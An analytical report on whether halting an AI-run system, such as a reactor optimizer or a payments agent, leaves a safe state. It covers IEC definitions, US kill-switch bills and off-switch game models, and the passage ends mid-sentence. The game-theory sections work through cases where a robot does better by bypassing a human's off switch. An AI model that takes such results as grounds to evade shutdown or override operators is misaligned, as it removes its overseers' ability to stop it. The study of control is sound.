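# Whether halting an AI-run system leaves a safe state

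## What is halted and what counts as a safe state

A shutdown control ends the operation of a machine or program, on command or automatically. Examples include the red button on a lathe, the relay that cuts power to a motor, and the administrator's command that kills a program on a server. Many proposals for controlling artificial intelligence, including some bills before legislatures, rely on people switching off a system that misbehaves, and they tend to assume that the situation is safe once the system is off. That is often a fair assumption for a program that only answers questions on a screen. It is much less obviously fair for a program that runs a chemical plant or a power grid, where equipment may still be hot, under pressure or moving after the software stops.

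The question is when halting an AI-run system leaves everything else in a safe state. We assume throughout that the stop works every time. Whether an AI system would obey a stop command is a separate question with its own literature.

### Four ways to switch off a reactor

One example is a steel chemical reactor in which a liquid turns into polymer, the raw material of plastics and synthetic rubber. The reaction gives off heat, which is carried away by water running through a jacket around the vessel. A learned optimizer, a program that got its strategy from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote, sets the target temperature and the rate at which fresh feed should flow in, and simpler equipment handles everything else.

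This is only slightly ahead of current practice. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) used reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score) to train a program for an industrial polymerization reactor, though only in simulation.

"Switching it off" could mean four different things here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

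The most literal way to halt the system is to stop the model, either by ending the program or by cutting power to the computer it runs on. At first nothing changes in the reactor, because the plant's control system still has the last temperature and flow targets and the simpler controllers keep following them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the old targets stay suitable. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, distinguish continuous plants, where the aim is usually to hold a steady condition, from batch plants, where some quantities have to follow a profile over time. Keeping the last target is a decent stopgap in a continuous plant, but in a batch plant the right temperature for the first hour may be wrong for the second.

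Brandner and Lucia give a toy recipe for filling a tank, which starts the feed pump at a certain rate, waits until the level reaches a certain height, then stops the pump. In their method, the learned program supplies these numbers as the batch runs. If the program halts after supplying the pump rate but before supplying the height, the pump keeps running because the step meant to stop it has no number to compare the level with. Any competent engineer would set a default height beforehand, and that default would be what makes the halt safe.

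A halt can also leave the model running and remove only its authority over the equipment. The model still reads the sensors and computes targets, but the equipment no longer acts on them. A simpler controller, an older model or a human crew sets the targets instead, and whichever takes over is called the fallback.

One real plant has this arrangement. At Yokkaichi in Japan, the rubber maker ENEOS Materials lets a learned controller run part of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. The automation company behind the controller, Yokogawa (2023), announced its formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. It has now run for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored. For six months before it got control, the model had no authority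 at all: operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. They can also take control away again. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff explain why the AI did not worry them: "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". (DCS stands for distributed control system, the plant's ordinary computer control.)

Going back to normal is probably easy for this column, but normal operation there relies on people. Before the AI arrived, they adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes because the plant's existing automatic controls could not do the job well enough. The AI sets those valves directly, so taking away its authority gives the task back to people. If nobody took over, the valves would presumably stay where the AI had left them while the liquid level drifted. In the reactor example, by contrast, the optimizer only sets targets,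 so halting it leaves a working temperature controller behind. Neither account of the Yokkaichi column describes a halt in the middle of an upset, so the staff's expectation that going back is easy remains largely untested. During the first 35-day run, some operators were nervous enough to phone and ask whether they could stop it.

Stopping the physical process is a bigger step. A person or an automatic device shuts off the feed and lets the reaction run down. The material already in the vessel keeps reacting and giving off heat, so the cooling water has to keep flowing and the stirrer should keep turning. The reactor's process safety time is how long it can go without cooling and stirring before something harmful happens, if nothing intervenes.

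"Stopped" can also describe several conditions. An emergency shutdown stops a whole unit rapidly, outside the planned sequence, and may leave valves and equipment in different positions from a normal shutdown. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) warns plant workers about this in *Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024), a one-page safety bulletin. A reactor on standby makes no product but still has material and energy in it.

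A halt can also interrupt the service to customers, such as another factory that may need the polymer every day. The process and the service can each stop while the other continues. With a full storage tank, the reactor might stand idle for a week before any customer notices. If the reactor keeps running on stale targets, the product may drift out of specification, and customers then get nothing they can use even though no equipment has stopped.

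Here, "halting" an AI system means ending its operation or its authority to act. A halt may lead to a process stop or a loss of service, but the term does not cover these effects.

### What is left when the optimizer goes

Himmel and colleagues describe a plant's controls as a hierarchy of layers, each working on its own timescale, with the top layer searching for the economically best operating point. Engineers call this search real-time optimization, and it predates the current interest in machine learning. *ARRTOC* (2023), a paper on making its results robust to disturbances, describes it in the standard way, as finding the best set points (target values) for the controllers below while respecting the plant's operating limits.

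The controllers below are mostly of a type called PID, for proportional-integral-derivative. A PID controller measures how far some quantity is from its set point and corrects for the difference. In Brandner and Lucia's notation, $x_k$ is the measured state at time step $k$, $x_{ss}$ is the set point, and the error is $e_k = x_k - x_{ss}$. The control signal $u_k$, which could be the opening of the cooling valve, is then

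$$u_k = u_{ss} + K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum e_k\, \Delta t + K_D\, \dot{e}_k$$

Here $u_{ss}$ is the signal when the plant is steady at the set point. The other three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each response. Reactors often have two such loops in a cascade. The slower loop compares the reactor's temperature with its target and sets a target for the jacket's temperature, and the faster loop holds the jacket at that target.

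The formula has no term for the source or age of $x_{ss}$, so after a halt the loop will hold a stale target as tightly as a fresh one. It also has no term for a maximum temperature. Brandner and Lucia note that such limits enter only indirectly, through the tuning of the gains. In their design the learned program sets the gains too, so a halt could also freeze them at values that suited whatever phase the batch was in.

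An independent safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, automatically stops equipment when a measured value crosses a set limit. Engineers call this a trip. They keep the system separate so that a fault in the optimizer or the basic controllers cannot disable it. At Yokkaichi, the existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block or force an action under fixed conditions) stayed active beneath the AI. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," ENEOS's Yoshiro Sakura told the conference that Control Global covered. Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi gives much the same account in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), and says the existing safety functions reassured the operators.

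The operators are the remaining layer. They watch the rest, choose targets when the optimizer doesn't, and can order a shutdown.

Halting the optimizer leaves the basic controllers, the safety system and the people in place, but they don't do its job unless somebody has arranged for it. Suppose the optimizer stops, nobody revises its targets, and the incoming feed becomes more reactive. The temperature loop opens the cooling valve until it is fully open. The temperature then climbs to the limit, and the safety system trips the reactor. The plant has worked as its designers intended, but halting the software has led, perhaps hours later, to a shutdown of the physical process that no one decided on.

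### A state of the equipment

The usual engineering definition of a safe state comes from the vocabulary part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or equipment under control, is the machinery or plant itself. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment.

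This definition seems to say little, but it does make the safe state a state of the equipment, and the IEC adds in a note that the control system is separate and distinct from the equipment. "The AI is off" therefore cannot be a safe state in this sense, because it describes a controller. Somebody has to check the reactor itself to find out whether it is safe. Related standards use the same wording but apply it to other things. According to a glossary from Schneider Electric, a maker of control equipment, the process-industry standard IEC 61511-1 defines the safe state as a state of the process, and another standard defines it as a state of a motor drive.

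A further note matters more. On the way from a dangerous condition to the final safe state, the equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states. And in some situations a safe state "exists only so long as the EUC is continuously controlled", which may be for a short time or indefinitely. The reactor with its feed shut off is like this. It is safe while the cooling runs and something regulates the cooling. If the halt takes the basic controllers down along with the optimizer, for instance because both run on the same computer, the safe state may go with them. None of this is a response to AI: the same note already stands in the IEC's 1997 draft of the document. (Definitions for artificial intelligence, as a class of software technology, first come in with the IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition.)

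Here, a safe state is a condition of the controlled process in which harm is prevented, whether that condition holds by itself or only while something keeps controlling it. This definition leaves out the supply of the product, one of the four things a switch can end. The IEC ties the equipment's risk to what arises from the equipment or from its interaction with its control system, and that doesn't easily cover a factory or a patient going without the product. The reactor could be in a safe state while people who depended on its output come to harm.

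### Springs, aircraft and Bainbridge's distinction

Some equipment is fail-safe, meaning that it reaches a safe state without further action when it loses power or control. For example, compressed air holds the reactor's feed valve open against a spring, and if the air or the control signal fails, the spring pushes the valve shut. The safe position depends on what the valve is for. The cooling water valve should spring open, but it provides no cooling unless a pump or a raised tank pushes water through it. A reactor may therefore not be fail-safe as a whole even if all its valves are.

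The IEC's 1997 draft avoids the term "fail safe" because the concept helps where the ways of failing are well defined and complexity is fairly low, which is not true of all the systems the standard covers. The 2010 edition accepts the principle where a design also meets the standard's requirements. The ways a learned optimizer can fail do not seem well defined, though those of the valve it controls can be.

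Machine builders have long treated cutting the power as the safe state. Pilz, which makes safety controls for machines, calls that the right choice wherever stopping is safe, but warns that a "hard stop" may create further hazards. Schneider Electric's glossary describes two ways to stop a motor. "Safe torque off" removes the driving power at once and lets the motor stop without control. "Safe stop 1" slows the motor under control before removing the power, so the controller has to keep working while the machine stops.

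An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state, so its essential systems have to be fail-operational, meaning they are designed to keep working after a fault. Aircraft carry spares, such as a second engine or several flight computers, so that they can still fly after losing one.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) writes that where shutting down is "simple and low-cost", the straightforward solution is to do it automatically. Problems arise with processes that, because of complexity, cost or other factors, "must be stabilized rather than shut-down", and she gives the example of an aircraft in flight.

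Because her list includes cost, some of the processes that "must" be stabilised could stop without hurting anyone and would only lose a lot of money. Those count as safe stops here, though the potential loss may well make people slower to stop them.

She also asks who should act, and her answer depends on how quickly a failure develops. A person can shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds, as in a pressurized-water nuclear reactor, needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, nobody should build the process. Even several minutes is not long. In plants that people ran by hand, she reports, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process.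 A crew that has to take over a reactor because someone has just halted the optimizer doesn't get that time.

The reactor can fall on either side of Bainbridge's distinction, depending on when it is halted. It can simply stop when it is empty and cold. But halfway through a batch it is full of reacting material, and something has to hold the temperature until the heat is gone, so it is then more like the aircraft.

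## What AI shutdown proposals assume about the state after the stop

A shutdown law could require someone to arrange in advance for a person or another system to take over a half-finished batch when the optimizer stops. The American proposals of 2026 mostly address whether a stop is possible and who may order it, because their sponsors are worried about AI systems that nobody can stop. A few clauses deal with the aftermath, and where they appear in the text matters a lot.

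### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed of these proposals is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. (The copy on Lieu's website carries a stamp from ten days earlier.)

The bill covers a company if it offers an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, and the system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A controller like the one on the Yokkaichi column is presumably far too small to qualify. But a factory that runs its controls on a large supplier's general-purpose model would depend on a covered system without being covered itself.

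Subsection (b) is about being able to stop. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring each covered company to keep the technical means to do four things:

- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce outputs
- terminate users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
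- shut the system down

All four act on the model or on people's access to it, and none acts on whatever the model was controlling.

While making these rules, the Secretary also "shall consider" whether to require graduated measures that match how severe and immediate the risk is. These include slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and "transitioning an operation dependent on such technology to a backup system" or to an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

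The drafters did see the problem, and their backup clause is close to what a control engineer would ask for, because it concerns the operation that relies on the AI. But the Secretary only has to consider backups, and could decide that they cost too much and issue rules without them. It is also unclear how far an AI company could carry out such a transition. It can move its customers to an earlier version from its own servers, but it usually can't hand a factory over to a human crew, because the crew works for the factory.

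Subsection (c) lets the Secretary order a stop, but only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such an incident could be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It could also be the AI concealing something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The Secretary may then order a response from the company that is "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which can include the four stopping actions.

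The duty to consider critical infrastructure is in paragraph (b)(2), which governs rulemaking, and not in subsection (c), which governs emergency orders. An emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, so it has to reflect how dangerous the AI has been but not how much depends on it. Suppose a model that sets the pumping rates at forty waterworks has hidden something from its monitors. Stopping it everywhere could be a proportionate response to the concealment and still leave all forty waterworks with no one to run the pumps.

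Subsection (c) refers to the four stopping actions in (b)(1)(A), and it too leaves out the move to a backup system in (b)(2)(A). Because the order "may include" the four actions, the Secretary could presumably order something else, such as a move to a backup. But a backup would exist only if the earlier rules had required one or somebody had built one anyway.

Most Secretaries would probably think about the power grid without a reminder, especially since they would be acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose job is to protect infrastructure. But the bill includes the reminder only in the part where people have three months to think, not where somebody has to decide quickly. One of the bill's own examples of a loss-of-control scenario is an AI that goes against its operator's instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure",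 so the drafters expected some of these orders to affect models doing critical work.

Once the order arrives, the company must preserve the model's weights (its learned parameters) and telemetry (the records of its operation). It must also notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of how the order might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The bill sets no minimum notice before the stop. The company may petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the petition doesn't suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and an unanswered petition counts as denied. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. If a stop turned out to do more harm than good, reversing it by petition could take a week, though the Secretary could presumably reverse it sooner. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for switching the system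 back on.

Some of this could be included in the shutdown standards that the bill would have the agency publish within 180 days. Those standards would be voluntary and could be published three months after the binding rules.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for several AI measures, including mandatory kill switches, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

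### Other proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch and let them, rather than the government, decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, which blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Companies probably know more than a government department about who relies on their models, so they may be better at judging what a stop would do, but they also lose money when they stop.

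The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* quotes Kennedy as arguing, "A kill switch is basically an emergency shut-off. It's all it is." NDTV Profit reports that he has compared it to the shutoffs on heavy machinery and jet skis. A jet ski is safe when stopped because it floats and a rider who has fallen off can swim back to it, but it is a poor guide to machines that have no safe stopped state.

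Paul mainly objected to how much an open-ended mandate would cover. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". His example also raises the question of what the doctors would do if somebody pressed the switch.

The FRONTIER Act, another House bill from July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stopping development usually disrupts others less than stopping a service, because customers aren't yet using a model still in training.

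California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024 (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and, when doing so, to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. In this one respect it was better than the AI Kill Switch Act, because the duty would have applied at the moment of shutdown and to whoever was carrying it out. But a developer could have considered the risk and shut the model down anyway.

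Newsom has since moved partway back towards the idea of a kill switch. On September 18, 2026, he ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch as one option, according to The Indian Express (2026). The details are still open, including whether executives or regulators would control the switch. In the UK, an amendment on shutting down data centres would affect more than the AI model, because the same building may hold hospital records and payroll systems. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it "in a safe state", but does not define that phrase.

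The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would use it to begin a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI systems. The Halt would last until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which they think might take decades of research. The Halt is therefore a policy, much broader and longer than the shutdown of one system.

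Barnett and Scher list three drawbacks of the plan: it is difficult to implement, it isn't a complete strategy, and it slows down the benefits of AI. The third drawback describes what people lose when a new model never arrives. If the Halt also took away models that hospitals and utilities were already using, people would lose something they relied on and might have very little time to replace it. The agenda leaves room for this problem in an open research question about what emergency response plan AI projects and governments should have, including how they should mitigate immediate harm.

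### The argument in five premises

Behind the thought that a dangerous AI system is safe once it is off, there is an argument that takes several steps:

1. Stopping the AI ends the harmful activity.
2. The passage to the stopped state does no serious harm.
3. The stopped state stays safe for as long as the stop lasts.
4. People can get the AI's work done another way, or do without it.
5. Operation can resume safely.

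If all five are true, halting the AI is safe in the full sense that the stop causes nobody serious harm, either at the time or afterwards.

The premises can fail separately. A reactor might cool down without trouble, making the transition safe, but become unsafe two weeks later because of the material left in its pipes. Or the reactor might stay safe while a hospital runs out of tubing made from the reactor's polymer. The fourth premise covers this case, since few people would call the stop safe if patients died because of it.

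Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state the argument explicitly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They describe a "shutdown assumption" that people can identify dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it "without creating an even greater hazard". This report assumes that the first two conditions are met and that the stop itself succeeds. The third is a broad condition about the effects of the stop. They add that a plan for stopping has to settle which functions must continue through independent alternatives, which is the fourth premise again. They pay less attention to restarting.

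Their word "greater" points to a weaker conclusion that some defenders of shutdown prefer, which is that a stop only has to be safer than letting the AI carry on. This conclusion doesn't need any of the five premises in full. It needs a comparison between two courses of action, which may well favour stopping when an AI is actively doing damage. If letting it run would kill a hundred people and stopping it would kill ten, somebody should stop it. But a government that had treated "safer" as if it meant "safe" would have made no plans to protect those ten people.

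A law that only requires companies to have a switch depends very little on these premises. It assumes only that using the switch would sometimes be better than leaving it alone, which is surely true. Kennedy's bill, as he describes it, is a law of this kind, and so is most of subsection (b) of the AI Kill Switch Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the Act, writes in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* of keeping "a foot ready at the brake". People can want brakes in a car without believing that it is always safe to slam them on. The Indian Express reports a worry that abruptly shutting down AI systems could disrupt power grids and finance, which is a good reason to use the switch carefully but a weak reason not to have one.

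The Indian Express also reports concern that hackers could get control of a kill switch. If they could, just having one would expose people to shutdowns that no official or company had chosen, so what happens afterward would matter even under a law that never ordered a shutdown.

An emergency order under subsection (c) depends on much more. The actions it names all act on the model or on access to it, so it assumes that the harm ends when the model does. The Secretary must judge on the day whether the transition is safe and whether people can manage without the AI. The subsection sets no time limit or terms for restarting, so it does not address the third and fifth premises. SB 1047 was more cautious about the second and fourth, since its infrastructure clause only makes sense if a shutdown can hurt people. A suspension of development under the FRONTIER Act satisfies those two fairly easily.

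Barnett and Scher's plan depends most heavily on the third premise, because their stop might last for decades. They explicitly make safe resumption a condition of ending it, but they mean resuming AI progress without a catastrophe. A utility reconnecting an old control system after years without it would have different concerns.

### What carries on after the model stops

The first premise looks like the safest of the five, since if the stop works, the AI does nothing more, nearly by definition. But the harm ends at that moment only if it depended on the AI's continuing output. For example, if an AI agent is working its way through a company's network and choosing each step as it goes, stopping the model stops the intrusion, unless the agent has already left something behind. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that disconnecting a model or revoking its permissions is a practical and effective safeguard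 in many settings.

Halting an AI agent doesn't cancel payments it has already scheduled or sent. According to NDTV Profit, AI agents can now make digital payments with limited human oversight. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has started paying fraudulent invoices, and the company halts it at noon. The agent will issue no more payments, but the bank will still make a payment already scheduled for Friday unless somebody cancels it. A payment from that morning may have reached the fraudster, and getting it back could take the receiving bank's help or a court order. Similarly, if the agent wrote a small program and set it to run every night on somebody else's server, the program will keep running because it no longer needs the model.

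The agent's own records may be the quickest way to find out which payments to chase. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement to preserve telemetry could therefore be useful here, although its stated purpose is to help investigators work out what happened, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, an article on Lieu's website. (The article also mentions that the Commerce Department had restricted access to two Anthropic models, an early case of a government limiting a service that people were using.)

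Often the AI only gives advice and a person acts on it. To take Paul's example, suppose a program that analyses prescriptions recommends too high a dose for 200 patients over a week, and their doctors accept the recommendation. Halting the program protects the next patient, but the 200 already have the tablets at home, and somebody has to identify and phone them. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that once people have acted on a harmful output, stopping its source may prevent further damage but leaves the earlier consequences in place.

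In the reactor, a bad output can keep doing harm after the halt. Suppose the optimizer sets the target temperature too high and an operator halts it. The temperature loop will keep holding the reactor at that target, and the optimizer, which might have lowered the target a few minutes later, no longer can. The operator needs to lower the target as well as halt the optimizer, and if there's only time for one, lowering the target is the better choice.

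The premise is weakest where the activity runs through several organisations. Suppose a retailer's AI agent orders ten times too much of a perishable chemical. The manufacturer's scheduling system plans the production, and a haulier's system books the tankers. When the retailer discovers the mistake and halts its agent, the other two systems carry on as designed. Sienicki and Sienicki, drawing on Nancy Leveson's work in systems engineering, note that harm can come from interactions among components that are all operating as designed. Stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too. The retailer can't interrupt the manufacturer's system, but it would probably phone to cancel the order, which would do more good than halting the agent.

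An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to a covered company. The retailer, the manufacturer and the haulier almost certainly aren't covered, since none of them earns $500 million a year from offering an AI system to others. If all three rented the same model, the government could order its maker to stop it, which would halt all three systems and could also halt the model for every other customer, including any waterworks. So the orders most likely to end an activity that has spread are also the most likely to affect people who had nothing to do with it. Some copies may still keep running. NDTV Profit reports that shutting down hardware in one jurisdiction often leaves workloads running in others, and that a developer may have no control over openly released models on other people's machines.

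Sienicki and Sienicki point out that redundancy can keep essential services running during a shutdown, but that extra instances of the hazardous process make it harder to interrupt. They conclude that a fallback must be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover. One option in the AI Kill Switch Act, moving an operation to an earlier version of the same model, does not always meet this requirement. Reverting is the right response if the latest update introduced the fault, but if the earlier version already had it, the harmful activity continues there.

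## Formal models in which being switched off costs nothing

A mathematical model of an off switch must assign a value to the situation after the machine is switched off. The best-known model sets this value to 0. That model was built to work out whether an AI would let people switch it off, a question set aside here. But the 0 is an assumption about what happens after the stop, and it affects how much the switch is worth.

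### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot can take an action whose utility for the human, $U$, is positive if the action would be good for her and negative if it would be bad. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's objective is to maximize her utility, so the two players share a goal.

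The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields $U$
- propose the action and wait, after which she either lets the robot act, yielding $U$, or switches it off, yielding 0
- switch itself off, yielding 0

The authors assign the 0 "without loss of generality", a mathematician's phrase for a choice that simplifies the working and doesn't affect the result.

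Suppose the human is rational, meaning here that she switches the robot off exactly when $U$ is negative. If the robot waits, the outcome is $U$ or 0, whichever is higher. If it decides alone, it has to go by the average, so it acts when the expected value $E[U]$ is positive and otherwise switches itself off. Its incentive to defer to her is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

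$\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information can't make a decision worse on average. Because the players share a payoff, $\Delta$ also measures how much the human gains from having the switch.

For example, let $U$ be +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so a robot deciding alone would switch itself off and get 0. If it waits, the human lets it act in the good case and stops it in the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the incentive to defer is 6 − 0 = 6.

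### Putting a cost on being off

Now suppose that the robot is the reactor's optimizer halfway through a batch, and that halting it does an amount of harm $c$. Being off is then worth $-c$, and the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,-c)] - \max(E[U],-c)$$

The same values of $U$ give the following results for each option. The incentive is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two alternatives.

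| Harm of halting, $c$ | Wait for the human | Act at once | Switch itself off | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.2 | −2 | −2 | 7.2 |
| 15 | 0 | −2 | −15 | 2 |
| 25 | −2 | −2 | −25 | 0 |

The switch is valuable because it lets the human replace a bad outcome with a better one. When halting does no harm ($c = 0$), pressing the switch reduces a loss of 20 to zero. At $c = 15$, it reduces the loss from 20 to 15, which is still worth doing but saves only 5, and only four times in ten. At $c = 25$, pressing would increase the loss from 20 to 25, so a rational human never presses, even if the AI is doing harm, and the switch has no value to her.

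As $c$ grows, the robot's incentive to wait rises slightly and then falls. When $c$ is small, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. The incentive rises because switching itself off always incurs the cost, while waiting incurs it only when she presses. Above $c = 2$, the better alternative is to act at once, and the incentive shrinks steadily to 0 at $c = 20$.

A halt that causes a loss also leaves less room for human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reworked the model for a human who picks the better option only with a certain probability, but kept the payoff from halting at 0. In the example above, if halting causes no loss, deferring to her remains worthwhile until she gets about 43 per cent of decisions wrong. At $c = 15$ the limit is about 12 per cent, mainly because stopping a good action by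 mistake now loses 25 (the 10 she would have gained and the 15 from the halt) instead of 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of human error in which the halt itself looks dangerous. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They attribute this to the toddler's limited reasoning, which is surely part of the reason, but an adult passenger would also hesitate to switch the car off in the fast lane of a motorway, because being in a driverless car in moving traffic doesn't have a value of 0.

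### Zero as a reference point

A defender of the model can reply that the 0 is only a reference point, like the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale. Adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome doesn't change any choice. The model can therefore assign 0 to the halted state, whatever that state is like, provided that $U$ is measured relative to being off. At $c = 15$ the action is then worth +25 or −5 instead of +10 or −20. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 25 = 15, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 5 = 13, and the incentive is 2, as in the table.

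If the human is rational and knows how acting compares with being off, the robot never loses by waiting for her, however harmful the halt is. The case $c = 25$ is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a positive incentive to wait only if acting might turn out either better or worse than being off. When $c = 25$, acting is better in both cases.

A negative $U$ now means that the AI is doing more harm than halting it would do, not just that it is doing harm. The human should press in that case and in no other, which is the comparison behind Sienicki and Sienicki's phrase "even greater hazard". Pressing whenever the AI does harm works when halting does no harm, but at $c = 25$ it lowers her average result from −2 to −4, and a robot acting only in her interests would do better to bypass her.

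Measuring from the halted state also hides any improvement to that state. Suppose the reactor's owners install backup cooling that cuts $c$ from 15 to 0. With the human at the switch, the expected result rises from 0 to 6. Measured relative to being off, it falls from 15 to 6, because the AI was worth more by comparison when halting it was dangerous. This doesn't affect the robot's decision, but it would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between a reactor with backup cooling and one without.

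Treating a halt as harmless is a good approximation in some cases. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, ties the requirement to shut down to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between them. He concentrates on circumstances in which the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and almost any harm from halting is small compared with that. The approximation is much worse for an optimizer that is wasting feedstock in a reactor full of hot liquid, where halting could do more harm than the waste.

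### What the human has to know

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each player see only part of the situation. It also gives being off its own payoff, $u_o(S)$, which can vary with the state of the world $S$, while the payoff from acting is $u_a(S)$. In one version, the human lets the robot act if she expects $u_a(S) - u_o(S)$ to be positive and switches it off if she expects it to be negative. This is the right comparison because it includes the harm of halting.

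In the main example, though, $u_o$ is 0 in every state. A human wants to delete some files and knows which of two operating systems her computer runs. The robot knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. If the robot always waits for her decision, the expected payoff is 1. If it runs code written for the older system without asking, and waits only when the code was written for the newer one and could crash her computer, the expected payoff is 7/4. So even a robot that shares her goals and faces a perfectly rational human should sometimes bypass the switch.

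The human may not know how much harm halting would do. Suppose that halting the optimizer does no harm when the reactor is empty and 25 units of harm when it is full. The two cases are equally likely, and only the optimizer knows which one holds. The human knows $U$, which has the same probabilities as before, but she has to use the average harm of 12.5. She therefore switches the optimizer off when $U$ is −20, which is right if the reactor is empty and wrong if it is full. The expected result is 1 if the optimizer always waits for her and 2 if it bypasses her when the reactor is full.

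No plant designer would want an optimizer that overrides the operator whenever the vessel is full. If the operator learns whether the reactor is full, the optimizer can always defer to her and the expected result is still 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. They also show that a limited channel can make deference less attractive than having no channel at all. One gauge next to the stop button would be enough for the reactor, but the harm of halting a model that serves thousands of customers depends on facts scattered among all of them, which no gauge shows.

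Some models leave out what happens after shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats shutdown as the agent reaching a state it can't leave, which ends the run. People then choose what to do next and can start a new run. That is a sensible way to study whether an agent resists shutdown, but the model doesn't cover later effects, such as a batch overheating an hour after the agent stops.

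### Agents compared with doing nothing

Research on side effects has a similar problem. A side effect is damage that an agent does on the way to its goal, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Designers can't list every kind of damage in advance, so some researchers subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward, based on how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, which is often the world in which the agent does nothing.

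Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at time $t$ as

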